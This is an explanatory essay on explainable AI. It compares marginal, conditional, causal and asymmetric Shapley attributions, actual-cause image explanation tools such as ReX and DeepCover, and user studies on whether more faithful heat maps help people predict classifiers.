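A direct test would show one group the students' edits and another group the algorithms' edits, then have both predict how the network would label new digits. The students' edits may do badly, because almost everyone already knows what a good 5 looks like, and a picture of one tells them little about why this network read a slightly untidy 5 as a 3. The explanations that people produce most naturally may therefore not teach them the most. But people can't learn from an edit they can't see, so the most useful edit may be the smallest change that a person can recognise,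 such as a single short rotor blade.

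## Dividing a bicycle-rental forecast among its causes

A feature attribution gives every feature a share of the credit for a model's output, whereas an edited digit or loan application shows one way to change the output. Dividing the credit is difficult when some features cause others. If a model forecasts many bicycle rentals on a warm day in July, the credit could go to the temperature or to the season that caused it. Researchers disagree about the right division, largely because they disagree about whether an explanation should describe how the software works or how the world works.

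### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value is one of the most popular ways to divide the credit. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP, the attribution method from the loan and house-price experiments, is based on it.

Suppose a model gives patients a disease risk of 80% if they have both a fever and a cough, and 0% otherwise. Half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and the two symptoms are unrelated. The average prediction is then 20%, so the prediction for a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above average.

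To divide the 60 points, one reveals the symptoms one at a time. Someone who learns about the fever should expect a prediction of 40%, and learning about the cough raises this to 80%. In this order, the fever contributes 20 points and the cough 40. In the opposite order, the cough contributes 20 and the fever 40. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders, so each symptom gets 30 points. In general,

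*φ<sub>i</sub>* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of features that come before feature *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the output one should expect when only those features are known. With seven features there are 5,040 orders.

The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.
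- A feature that never changes the expected output gets nothing.
- Two features that always make the same contribution get equal shares.
- If *v* is the sum of two other such functions, each share is the sum of the shares under those two.

### What to assume about the missing features

To calculate *v*(*S*), one has to assume something about the features that are not yet known. This was easy for the fever and the cough because they were unrelated. For related features, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, compare three options:

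- **Marginal:** draw the missing features from the whole data set, regardless of the known ones.
- **Conditional:** draw them from cases that match the known features.
- **Causal:** set the known features by intervention, do(*X<sub>S</sub>* = *x<sub>S</sub>*), on a causal graph of the world, so that only their effects change.

The loan-default study called the marginal version "interventional" because it intervenes on the numbers entered into the software. The causal version instead intervenes on the things those numbers describe.

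Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead restrict the orders to those in which known causes come before their effects. They use the conditional version to fill in missing features. Restricting the orders means that features making the same contribution no longer have to get equal shares. Frye and colleagues argue that if one feature completely determines another, the first may deserve all the credit.

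In a simplified version of the bicycle problem, *X*<sub>1</sub> is a score for the season and *X*<sub>2</sub> is a score for the temperature. Both average 0, and *X*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 × *X*<sub>1</sub> + noise. The model outputs *X*<sub>2</sub> and ignores *X*<sub>1</sub>. On the day in question, *X*<sub>1</sub> is 10 and *X*<sub>2</sub> is 8, so there are 8 points to divide.

In the marginal version, learning the season does not change the forecast, because the temperature still comes from the whole year's data, so the temperature gets all 8 points.

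In the causal version, setting the season to 10 raises the expected temperature to 5. If the season comes first, it gets 5 points and the temperature gets the other 3. If the temperature comes first, it gets 8 points and the season gets none. Averaging the two orders gives the season 2.5 points and the temperature 5.5. The asymmetric version counts only the order that starts with the season, so the season gets 5 points and the temperature gets 3.

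Now suppose that *X*<sub>2</sub> causes *X*<sub>1</sub> instead, but the data look the same. For example, a model might forecast hotel occupancy from the season, now *X*<sub>2</sub>, and ignore the temperature, now *X*<sub>1</sub>. Heating the air doesn't change the season, so setting *X*<sub>1</sub> to 10 leaves the expected value of *X*<sub>2</sub> at 0. The causal shares become 0 and 8, although the model's formula hasn't changed.

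| Shares of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub> causes *X*<sub>2</sub> | *X*<sub>2</sub> causes *X*<sub>1</sub> | A hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 8 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 8 |
| Conditional | 2.5 and 5.5 | 2.5 and 5.5 | 2.5 and 5.5 |
| Causal | 2.5 and 5.5 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 8 |
| Asymmetric | 5 and 3 | 0 and 8 | 2.5 and 5.5 |

The conditional shares stay the same in every column because a warm day is evidence of summer whichever way the arrow points.

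### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues tried these methods on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Its features were the number of days since the start of 2011, two measures of the season, and four of the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second.

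The marginal shares were almost the same for both forecasts and went mainly to temperature. The asymmetric shares went mostly to the season. The causal shares were split between temperature and season, and differed between the two days.

Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural. They cite norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. The marginal shares don't reflect that 13°C in Washington is cool for October but mild for December. However, Heskes and colleagues also cite evidence that people tend to credit the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours the asymmetric version. The psychology therefore supports including the season but doesn't settle how much credit it should get.

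The asymmetric version also has a technical weakness. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no features is "yes", and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets a share of 0.25. If the user specifies that the first feature comes before the second, the shares become 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second.

Both methods depend on what the user knows about the world. The software package *shapr* (2025) can calculate either, but the user has to supply at least a rough causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also say whether a hidden factor explains the links within each group of features. In the bicycle example, Heskes and colleagues assumed a hidden factor for the two measures of season and none for the weather, though they admitted they didn't know how the weather variables affected each other. A wrong assumption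 would change the shares, and the user couldn't detect the mistake from the model's forecasts.

### Faithful to the software or to the world

Dominik Janzing and two colleagues at Amazon argued for marginal shares in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, which distinguishes a feature's true value from the value entered into the algorithm. In their example, two yes-or-no features always agree in the data, and the model outputs the first and ignores the second. The conditional version gives each feature half the credit, while the marginal version gives it all to the first.

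SHAP's inventors proposed the conditional version in theory but used the marginal one in their software as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct one, and warn other researchers against trying to bring the software closer to the conditional version.

The strict focus on inputs can hide influences that matter, though, for example to an auditor looking for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The marginal share was large for marital status and fairly small for sex. When they put age, sex, race and native country before the other features, sex received the largest share, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

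Conditional shares can also help when the model is only a means of studying the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal shares. Conditional shares are therefore a reasonable way to choose which genes to test next, but a high share doesn't establish that a gene affects the response, because conditional shares don't distinguish causes from effects, as the table above shows.

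Changing a model's inputs does sometimes reveal causes in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under demanding conditions, changing a feature changes the predictions on average exactly when that feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. The data must include every relevant variable and no consequences of the outcome, and the model must match the probabilities in the data precisely. A model that predicts storms from a barometer alone would not meet these conditions, because it leaves out air pressure. Even when the conditions hold, changing the season would not change the predictions if season affects rentals only through temperature, because season would not be a direct cause.

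Amir-Hossein Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that disputes like this persist because researchers have neglected the ground truth that could settle them, which is a structural causal model of the system in question. Karimi lists six questions about the data, the software and its decisions. He proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all of them, and that any other model gets at least one wrong.

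The proof establishes less than it seems to, because it defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives and assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two models. Karimi denies that this is circular. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which researchers rarely have but can try to approximate. This comparison is a reasonable way to define a goal, but it doesn't determine which system an explanation of a bicycle forecast should be about.

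Karimi says this depends on the question. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, and a question about a network's internal weights is about the software. Janzing and Heskes could probably both accept this. Causal Shapley values are used to answer a question about both, namely how the forecast would change if the season changed and the weather changed with it. A faithful answer requires both the software and a correct causal graph of the world, just as good advice on getting a loan required knowing how salary affects savings.

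Obtaining the graph is the hard part. Karimi acknowledges that several graphs often remain possible even with unlimited data, and recommends using approximate graphs that users help correct. Until someone has checked the graph, the marginal version seems the safer default for explaining what the software did, but it should come with a warning that it doesn't show why the day was warm.

### Reading a share as advice

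Even when the features are unrelated, people can easily misread a share. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with one feature, *x*, that outputs 2 − (*x* − 1)². The feature averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, so the average output is 0. For someone with *x* = 1, the output is 2, so the feature's share is +2. This person might conclude that a higher *x* would raise the output further, but 2 is already the maximum.

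Another of their examples is a model that multiplies several unrelated features, each with an average of 0. If there are two features, with values of 1 and 100, each gets a share of 50. Such shares don't show which value was unusual.

The other objections apply to particular versions. Suppose the cough in the earlier example appears in the data twice, under two names. The conditional version then raises the fever's share from 30 points to 33.3 and gives each copy of the cough 13.3, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. The marginal version has to run the model on impossible cases, such as a freezing day in July, and its shares depend on the model's predictions for them. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases SHAP generated, so the explanations looked fair.

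*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of its features, each share depends only on that feature's own effect. For flexible models such as neural networks, no way of reading the shares from such a method is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

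If a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's share at the output minus the average output. Two models with the same output at the applicant's value and the same average output therefore give the feature the same share, even if one model's output rises as the feature increases from that value and the other's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for taking near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the result.

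The theorem shows only that the guarantee fails in the worst case, not that shares mislead people about a typical model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard data sets. They exempt linear models, and for other models they recommend the simpler method of changing the input, rerunning the model many times, and seeing how the output changes.

Their theorem covers the marginal version. Causal Shapley values are not linear in the required sense, since they gave 2.5 points to a feature that the model doesn't use. But they still don't avoid the theorem's conclusion, because all the versions are identical when there is only one feature.

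Chen and colleagues replied to Kumar and colleagues that having two versions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in the right setting. This answers the complaint about choosing between versions, but not the one about reading a share as advice. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. In the bicycle example, every version gives the season and temperature a combined 8 points. A joint score would avoid the dispute over how to divide those points, but it would not show which of the two mattered.

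### What people make of the shares

Heskes and colleagues write that their approach fits well with "natural human understanding". But they didn't test this on people, and they say that user studies should follow.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) report a small test of ordinary Shapley values in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They showed 34 people a decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease from fever and cough, and asked them to divide the credit for one patient's risk. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer people gave more credit to the fever, which came first in the tree, and fewer still gave more to the cough. This supports equal shares for two symptoms when neither causes the other, but it doesn't show how people would divide the credit between a season and the temperature it causes.

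*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) comes closer to the question with a user study that compares an interactive causal graph with SHAP charts. But the graph shows how the features affect each other and the prediction, and doesn't divide a prediction into causal shares, so a difference between the groups would be evidence about causal diagrams, not causal Shapley values.

Professionals also have trouble with the ordinary version. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model of people's incomes. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool that displays a model simple enough to plot one feature at a time. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

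Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed the problem with age. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education, which can make each feature look less important than it is. The data scientists did better with one tool than with the other, but the models behind the tools also differed, so the tools alone may not explain the difference.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. Participants were also inclined to deploy models despite suspicious signs, even when shown nonsensical explanations. More experienced participants were less inclined to do so.

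Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied a more specific mistake, drawing a conclusion that an explanation doesn't support. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could use the SHAP shares to say which features had mattered most, but four also used them to predict what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that because three of the shares were negative, the applicant must be too low on those features and should raise them. Kumar and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues had shown that this kind of inference is unsafe.

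Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Half saw SHAP shares, and the other half saw curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. One group received only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question. A third group used the full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that also showed them another explanation that could answer the question.

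Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The results for people who saw SHAP shares were:

| Support | Correct when the explanation held the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
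| Full Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Both chatbots helped significantly, and the full version helped more with the unanswerable questions. Part of the gain may have come from practice, since people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. They may also have learned that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. But they didn't choose it every time, because they also did better on the questions the explanation could answer.

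Ratings were again a poor guide to accuracy, because the groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand.

Causal shares could lead to another mistake of this kind. In the worked example, someone who sees that the season's share is 2.5 points may conclude that the software uses the season, when it uses only the temperature. Heskes and colleagues' method can split each share into a direct and an indirect part, which would show that all 2.5 points came through the temperature. It is an open question whether people would read the split correctly, and the "cannot tell" format would be a good way to test this.

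## Finding the parts of an image that caused its label

Searches for actual causes pick out a few facts that made the difference in a particular case, whereas attributions divide the credit among all the features. If a network labels a picture "bus", the search might return a small patch of pixels around the rear tyre. Researchers have built fast algorithms for finding such patches and measured the results in several ways, but they have rarely checked whether the patches help people understand the network.

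### Causes with a back-up

A natural test for a cause is to ask whether the result would have happened without it. This test fails when something else would have produced the same result. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of several arsonists who each drop a match when one match is enough to start the fire. The fire would still have started if any one of them had not dropped a match, so according to this test none of them caused it.

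Halpern and Pearl's definition fixes the test by allowing other things to change first. If the other arsonists had dropped nothing, the remaining one would have been decisive, which makes that arsonist a cause.

Halpern later revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Under the revised definition, we can hold other facts fixed only as they actually were, but a cause can consist of several facts together. All the matches together are then the cause of the fire, and each match is part of that cause. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause and his isn't.

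In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern had turned the idea into a number. A part's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + *k*),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the part becomes decisive. A part that is already decisive has a responsibility of 1, and a part that can never become decisive has a responsibility of 0.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bird" if at least two of the beak, wing and tail patches are visible. All three are visible in this picture.

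1. Mask the beak. The wing and tail are still visible, so the label stays. The same is true of the other patches, so none is decisive alone.
2. Mask the wing instead. The label stays again, but now masking the beak would change it. The beak needed one other change to become decisive, so *k* = 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. The wing and tail also get 1/2.
3. Start again with everything masked and reveal patches. One patch isn't enough for "bird", but any two are.

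Each pair of patches is therefore a sufficient explanation, meaning a set that produces the label by itself and contains no unnecessary patch. All three patches together are not, because any one of them could be removed without changing the label. Someone who sees only the explanation "beak and wing" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the tail doesn't matter or that covering the beak would change the label.

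### From random masks to responsibility

A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2<sup>50,176</sup> ways to choose which ones to mask. That is too many to try, so the algorithms find sets of pixels that are sufficient for the label but only approximately the smallest.

Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, borrowed a technique from software debugging that treats a line of code as suspicious if it runs more often when the program fails than when it works. Their tool, DeepCover, makes 2,000 randomly masked copies of a picture. If a copy keeps its label, DeepCover masks more of the next one, and if the label changes, it masks less. It then ranks the pixels by comparing how often the label stayed the same when each pixel was visible and when it was masked. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image, highest-ranked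 first, until the original label returns.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, replaced the random masks with a search guided by responsibility. The current version is a tool called ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier with every combination of rectangles masked, and note which combinations keep the label.
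3. Give each rectangle a responsibility based on these results.
4. Cut the rectangles in the smallest successful combination into four again and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
5. Stop when the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Repeat the process from 20 random starting cuts and average the results into a map.
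7. Add pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

In one example, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The map from a single starting cut is crude, but after 30 cuts it has clear peaks on either side of the person. The rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus". The front tyre isn't quite enough by itself, but it is when combined with a sliver of the rear one.

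ReX measures responsibility differently from the original formula. It divides 1 by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the part. In the bird example this also gives 1/2, but the two measures can disagree completely. If the classifier needed all three patches, each would be decisive, with an original responsibility of 1 but a ReX responsibility of 1/3. If any one patch were enough, the numbers would be the other way round. A high value on a ReX map therefore means that a region can produce the label with little help, not that the network would miss it. (The published pseudocode still contains the original formula, although the paper's worked example uses the new one.)

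### What the later theory adds

Chockler and Halpern (2024) justify testing only whether a set of pixels is sufficient and minimal. They prove that if no pixel affects another and some change to the pixels would change the label, then a set that is sufficient in every image under consideration and has no unnecessary pixels must also contain part of an actual cause.

They also argue that a picture can have several explanations. A network might label a cat correctly from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Mothilal and colleagues' earlier adaptation of Halpern's definition would accept only all of these parts together as an explanation.

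The analysis also covers labels that report an absence, such as "no tumour". Tumours are rare, so most scans with a given pixel value show no tumour, and almost any single pixel would seem to explain the label. Chockler and Halpern suggest considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring the explanation to hold with very high probability. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites. They say no existing tool can produce such an explanation, because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, which leaves no obvious way to rank the pixels.

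The assumption that pixels don't affect each other is disputed, even between papers that share an author. Chockler and Halpern suspect that pixels are causally connected and want future methods to take this into account. The ReX paper argues that independence is accurate, because covering one part of a photograph leaves the other pixels as they were. This seems right for a question about the software, but it would be wrong for a question about the photographed scene, where moving a lamp changes thousands of pixels at once. For inputs that do affect each other, *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the revised definition with the causal structure included.

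### Small, fast and mostly on the object

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues compared ReX with other tools that rank pixels, using ReX's last step to extract a sufficient set from each ranking. They measured each set's size and how much of it lay inside hand-drawn outlines of the object. They also covered part of some pictures with a black block that didn't change the label, and measured how much of the set lay outside the block. The table gives their results for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. VOC2012 and ECSSD are collections of images with outlined objects.

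| Tool | Size of set (ImageNet photos) | Inside the object (VOC2012) | Inside the object (ECSSD) | Outside the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3% | 64% | 62% | 97% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% | 32% | 67% | 85% |
| LIME | 6% | 30% | 65% | 89% |
| RISE | 10% | 29% | 55% | 88% |
| KernelSHAP | 67% | 16% | 24% | 92% |

ReX found the smallest sets, as it was designed to do. It took about 6 seconds per image, compared with 4 for Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals. For a vision transformer, another type of network, the sets were much larger, at 14% to 22% of the image.

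The 97% is less impressive than it looks. KernelSHAP's sets covered about two-thirds of each picture, and 92% of their area was outside the block. This suggests that the blocks were small and that a randomly placed set would also have scored around 90%. In the 2021 version of the test, more than 60% of the explanations did not overlap the block at all.

In a stronger test, Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 unrelated pictures. The networks then labelled these pictures "red panda", so the researchers knew roughly where the cause was. They counted a success when the area shared by the panda and the top-ranked pixels was at least half of their combined area. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7% of cases and the next best tool in 70.7%. When they raised the threshold to 70%, DeepCover's success rate fell to 9.8%, while RISE's was 25.7%.

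In these evaluations, people contributed only the outlines, and no participants saw the explanations. Sun and colleagues write that they "refrained from using human judges" and measured quality by size instead, although they also cite psychological research finding that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. If so, an algorithm that removes every unnecessary pixel may remove what makes the picture recognisable.

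### Faithful scraps

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 image classifiers. The average sufficient set covered between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the classifier, and different classifiers' sets often covered different parts of the same image. The best classifiers all misclassified one grey fox as a hyena. Their sufficient sets came from the middle and rear of its body and left out the black-tipped tail, which a person would probably look at first. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid the word "explanation" and doubt that such small sets would always work as explanations for people.

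The parts of an image that caused its label may not belong to the object. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that some networks stayed confident with 95% of the image masked, when people could see nothing meaningful in what remained. For ImageNet photographs, pixels from the border were enough to train and test a network. An explanation that showed these patterns would look like a mistake, but it would be faithful, because the patterns do predict the labels in the data.

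DeepCover's explanation for a picture labelled "cowboy hat" consists of the wearer's face. If the network did rely on the face, a developer needs to know that, but the explanation would score badly on a test of overlap with a human outline of the hat. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues accept that a good explanation may be unintuitive, yet they also treat overlap with human outlines as a measure of quality. Overlap measures how plausible an explanation seems to people rather than how faithful it is to the network, as does a radiologist's opinion of a heat map that highlights a hospital's stamp.

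Even when the cause has been planted in the image, scoring can penalise a faithful explanation. If a network recognises a red panda from its face, a ranking that puts only the face at the top will fail because it overlaps too little with the whole animal. Sun and colleagues noticed something similar in networks that an attacker had trained to misbehave when a small square appeared in the picture. DeepCover attributed the misbehaviour to only a small part of the square.

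Sufficient sets are also limited as explanations of the network, because they show which pixels are enough when everything else is blank, and a nearly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a set of pixels that was enough for the label "ladybug". Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to a kind of newt, although the network labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". In another picture, the network was 60% confident that it contained a washbasin, but only 4% confident when it received just the sufficient set. A sufficient set therefore shows only how the network labels those pixels on a blank background, and someone could easily read it as showing something broader about the network.

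Kelly and Chockler propose stricter requirements for an explanation. A complete explanation must be a set of pixels that produces the label on its own and whose removal from the full image changes the label. They also look for sets that reproduce the network's original confidence. On average, ReX needed about 4% of the image to recover the label but 53% to recover the confidence.

People may find it more useful to know how the network labels an image once the complete explanation is removed. When Kelly and Chockler removed a complete explanation, which included the muzzle, from a picture of a colobus monkey, the label became "guenon", another monkey. This answers the question of why the label was "colobus" rather than "guenon", and Miller found that people usually ask contrastive questions like this. However, Kelly and Chockler don't claim that their explanations are easier to interpret,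 and they didn't test them on people.

### Showing people more than one explanation

The best evidence on whether people understand such explanations comes from a related method, structured attention graphs, which *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced. A graph shows several sets of image patches that are each enough to produce the label, and how the network's confidence changes when one or two patches are missing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a user study in which people predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images. Their accuracy was 57% without an explanation and 86% with a graph. Heat maps did not significantly improve accuracy, which was slightly lower with them than with no explanation, perhaps because they drew attention to a single region.

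This is a large gain in forward simulation, and it fits the bird example, where someone who knows all three pairs can work out the effect of covering any patch. But the task suited the graphs, which already show the effects of removing patches, so people may have read some of the answers directly from them. Kelly and colleagues also object that the method counts a set of patches as sufficient if the network's confidence in the label passes a threshold chosen by the user, even if another label scores higher. So a graph might lead people to think a set of patches is enough for "bird" when the network would give those patches a different label.

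The number ReX assigns to each region may need its own test of whether people understand it. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, studied how people blame members of a group for a joint failure. The original responsibility formula counts only the shortest route to being decisive, but people's judgements also depended on the number of routes. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) adds that people consider how important someone seemed before anyone acted. These experiments were about people, not image regions, but they give a reason to doubt that readers of a responsibility map will interpret its numbers as the formula defines them.

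ReX can extract several explanations from one map, such as four for one photograph of a starfish. Researchers could therefore repeat the prediction task, giving participants one ReX explanation, several, or none. The task would use covered images whose answers the explanations don't already show.

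## Testing whether more faithful heat maps are better understood

Researchers who compare heat maps by their fidelity scores usually assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the system better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving people heat maps with four known levels of fidelity. People predicted what the system would do much better with fully faithful heat maps than with poor ones, but even with the fully faithful ones, more than half got fewer than 16 out of 20 answers right. Earlier studies compared heat maps from real methods and found little connection between fidelity scores and how well people did.

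### How researchers score a heat map

In a deletion test, a computer erases pixels step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's confidence in its original label after each step. If the heat map ranks the right pixels first, confidence should fall quickly. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes a common version that measures the area over the resulting curve, so a higher score is better. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. Confidence should rise quickly if the ranking is right.

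Other tests compare the heat map with a known location, usually a box someone has drawn around the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used several of these tests in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. In the pointing game, a heat map is correct if its brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the heat map and the box divided by their combined area, as in the red panda test.

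These tests can give conflicting results for the same heat map. Suppose a network's confidence that a picture shows a bicycle is 90% when at least one wheel is visible and 0% otherwise. A heat map divides the picture into ten patches and ranks the front wheel first and the rear wheel last. In the insertion test, confidence reaches 90% after one patch is added, which is the best possible result. In the deletion test, confidence stays at 90% until the last patch is removed, which is the worst possible result. The heat map passes the pointing game because its brightest point is on the bicycle. But if only the front wheel counts as highlighted, its IoU is low because one wheel fills a small part of the box.

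The results of deletion tests also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, such as black or a blur. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) notes the criticism that a method scores better if it internally uses the same replacement as the test. A half-deleted picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the network after each round of deletions, but then they are testing a different network from the one they wanted to explain.

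*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) points out that deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which a heat map ranks the pixels. Two heat maps with the same ranking would get the same score, even if they looked very different to a person because one had a small bright spot and the other a glow across the whole image.

Location tests usually treat human annotations as the correct answer, a practice that *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises. A faithful heat map would score badly on such a test for one network that Colin and colleagues studied, because the network told huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass.

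Planting the cause avoids this problem, and it also works for text. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), the experimenters gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these words could predict the label, and the model learned to predict it with over 97% accuracy. A faithful explanation would therefore have given these words nearly 100% of the importance. The model's attention scores, which people often read as a measure of importance, gave them 8.6%, though they made up 7.9% of the text.

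Judging heat maps by eye is also unreliable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce heat maps that don't depend on the model at all. They compare these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained network.

### Four levels of fidelity

Baer and colleagues simulated both the data and the classifier so that they would know the exact fidelity of each heat map. Each participant saw curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random. The researchers had added a peak or a valley 30 points wide somewhere in each curve. A peak made the curve Class A, and a valley made it Class B. The random part of the curve contained bumps of similar size, so it was hard to tell without the heat map which one determined the class.

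At 100% fidelity, the heat map covered the added peak or valley. For the other levels, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on the correct part of the curve. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing to every heat map, so the levels differed only in where the highlighted region lay. Even a fully faithful heat map only showed people where to look, and they still had to discover that peaks meant Class A and valleys meant Class B.

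Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps of only one level. They predicted the class of 20 training curves and saw the correct class after each prediction. To test forward simulation, they then predicted the class of 20 more curves, with heat maps but no feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Fidelity | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
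| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Failing to detect a drop in accuracy doesn't show that there was none. Baer and colleagues therefore ran two tests for each comparison, one to detect a drop and one to see whether they could rule out a drop of at least 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 predictions).

| Change in fidelity | Estimated drop in accuracy | Drop detected? | Drop of 10 points ruled out? |
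|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 points | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 points | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 points | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 points | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 points | No | Yes |

The comparison between 100% and 85% is inconclusive because the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Scores at 100% varied more than the researchers had assumed when they chose the sample size. The result therefore doesn't show that a small loss of fidelity is harmless. Baer and colleagues think real methods could plausibly differ by about this much, so a clear result would have been useful.

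They interpret the results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. This seems too strong. Accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing, so it had little room to fall further, and the two drops before that were similar in size. A steady decline that stops at chance fits the results about as well as a threshold does.

The 51 participants with fully faithful heat maps were also split in a way the averages don't show. Of these, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

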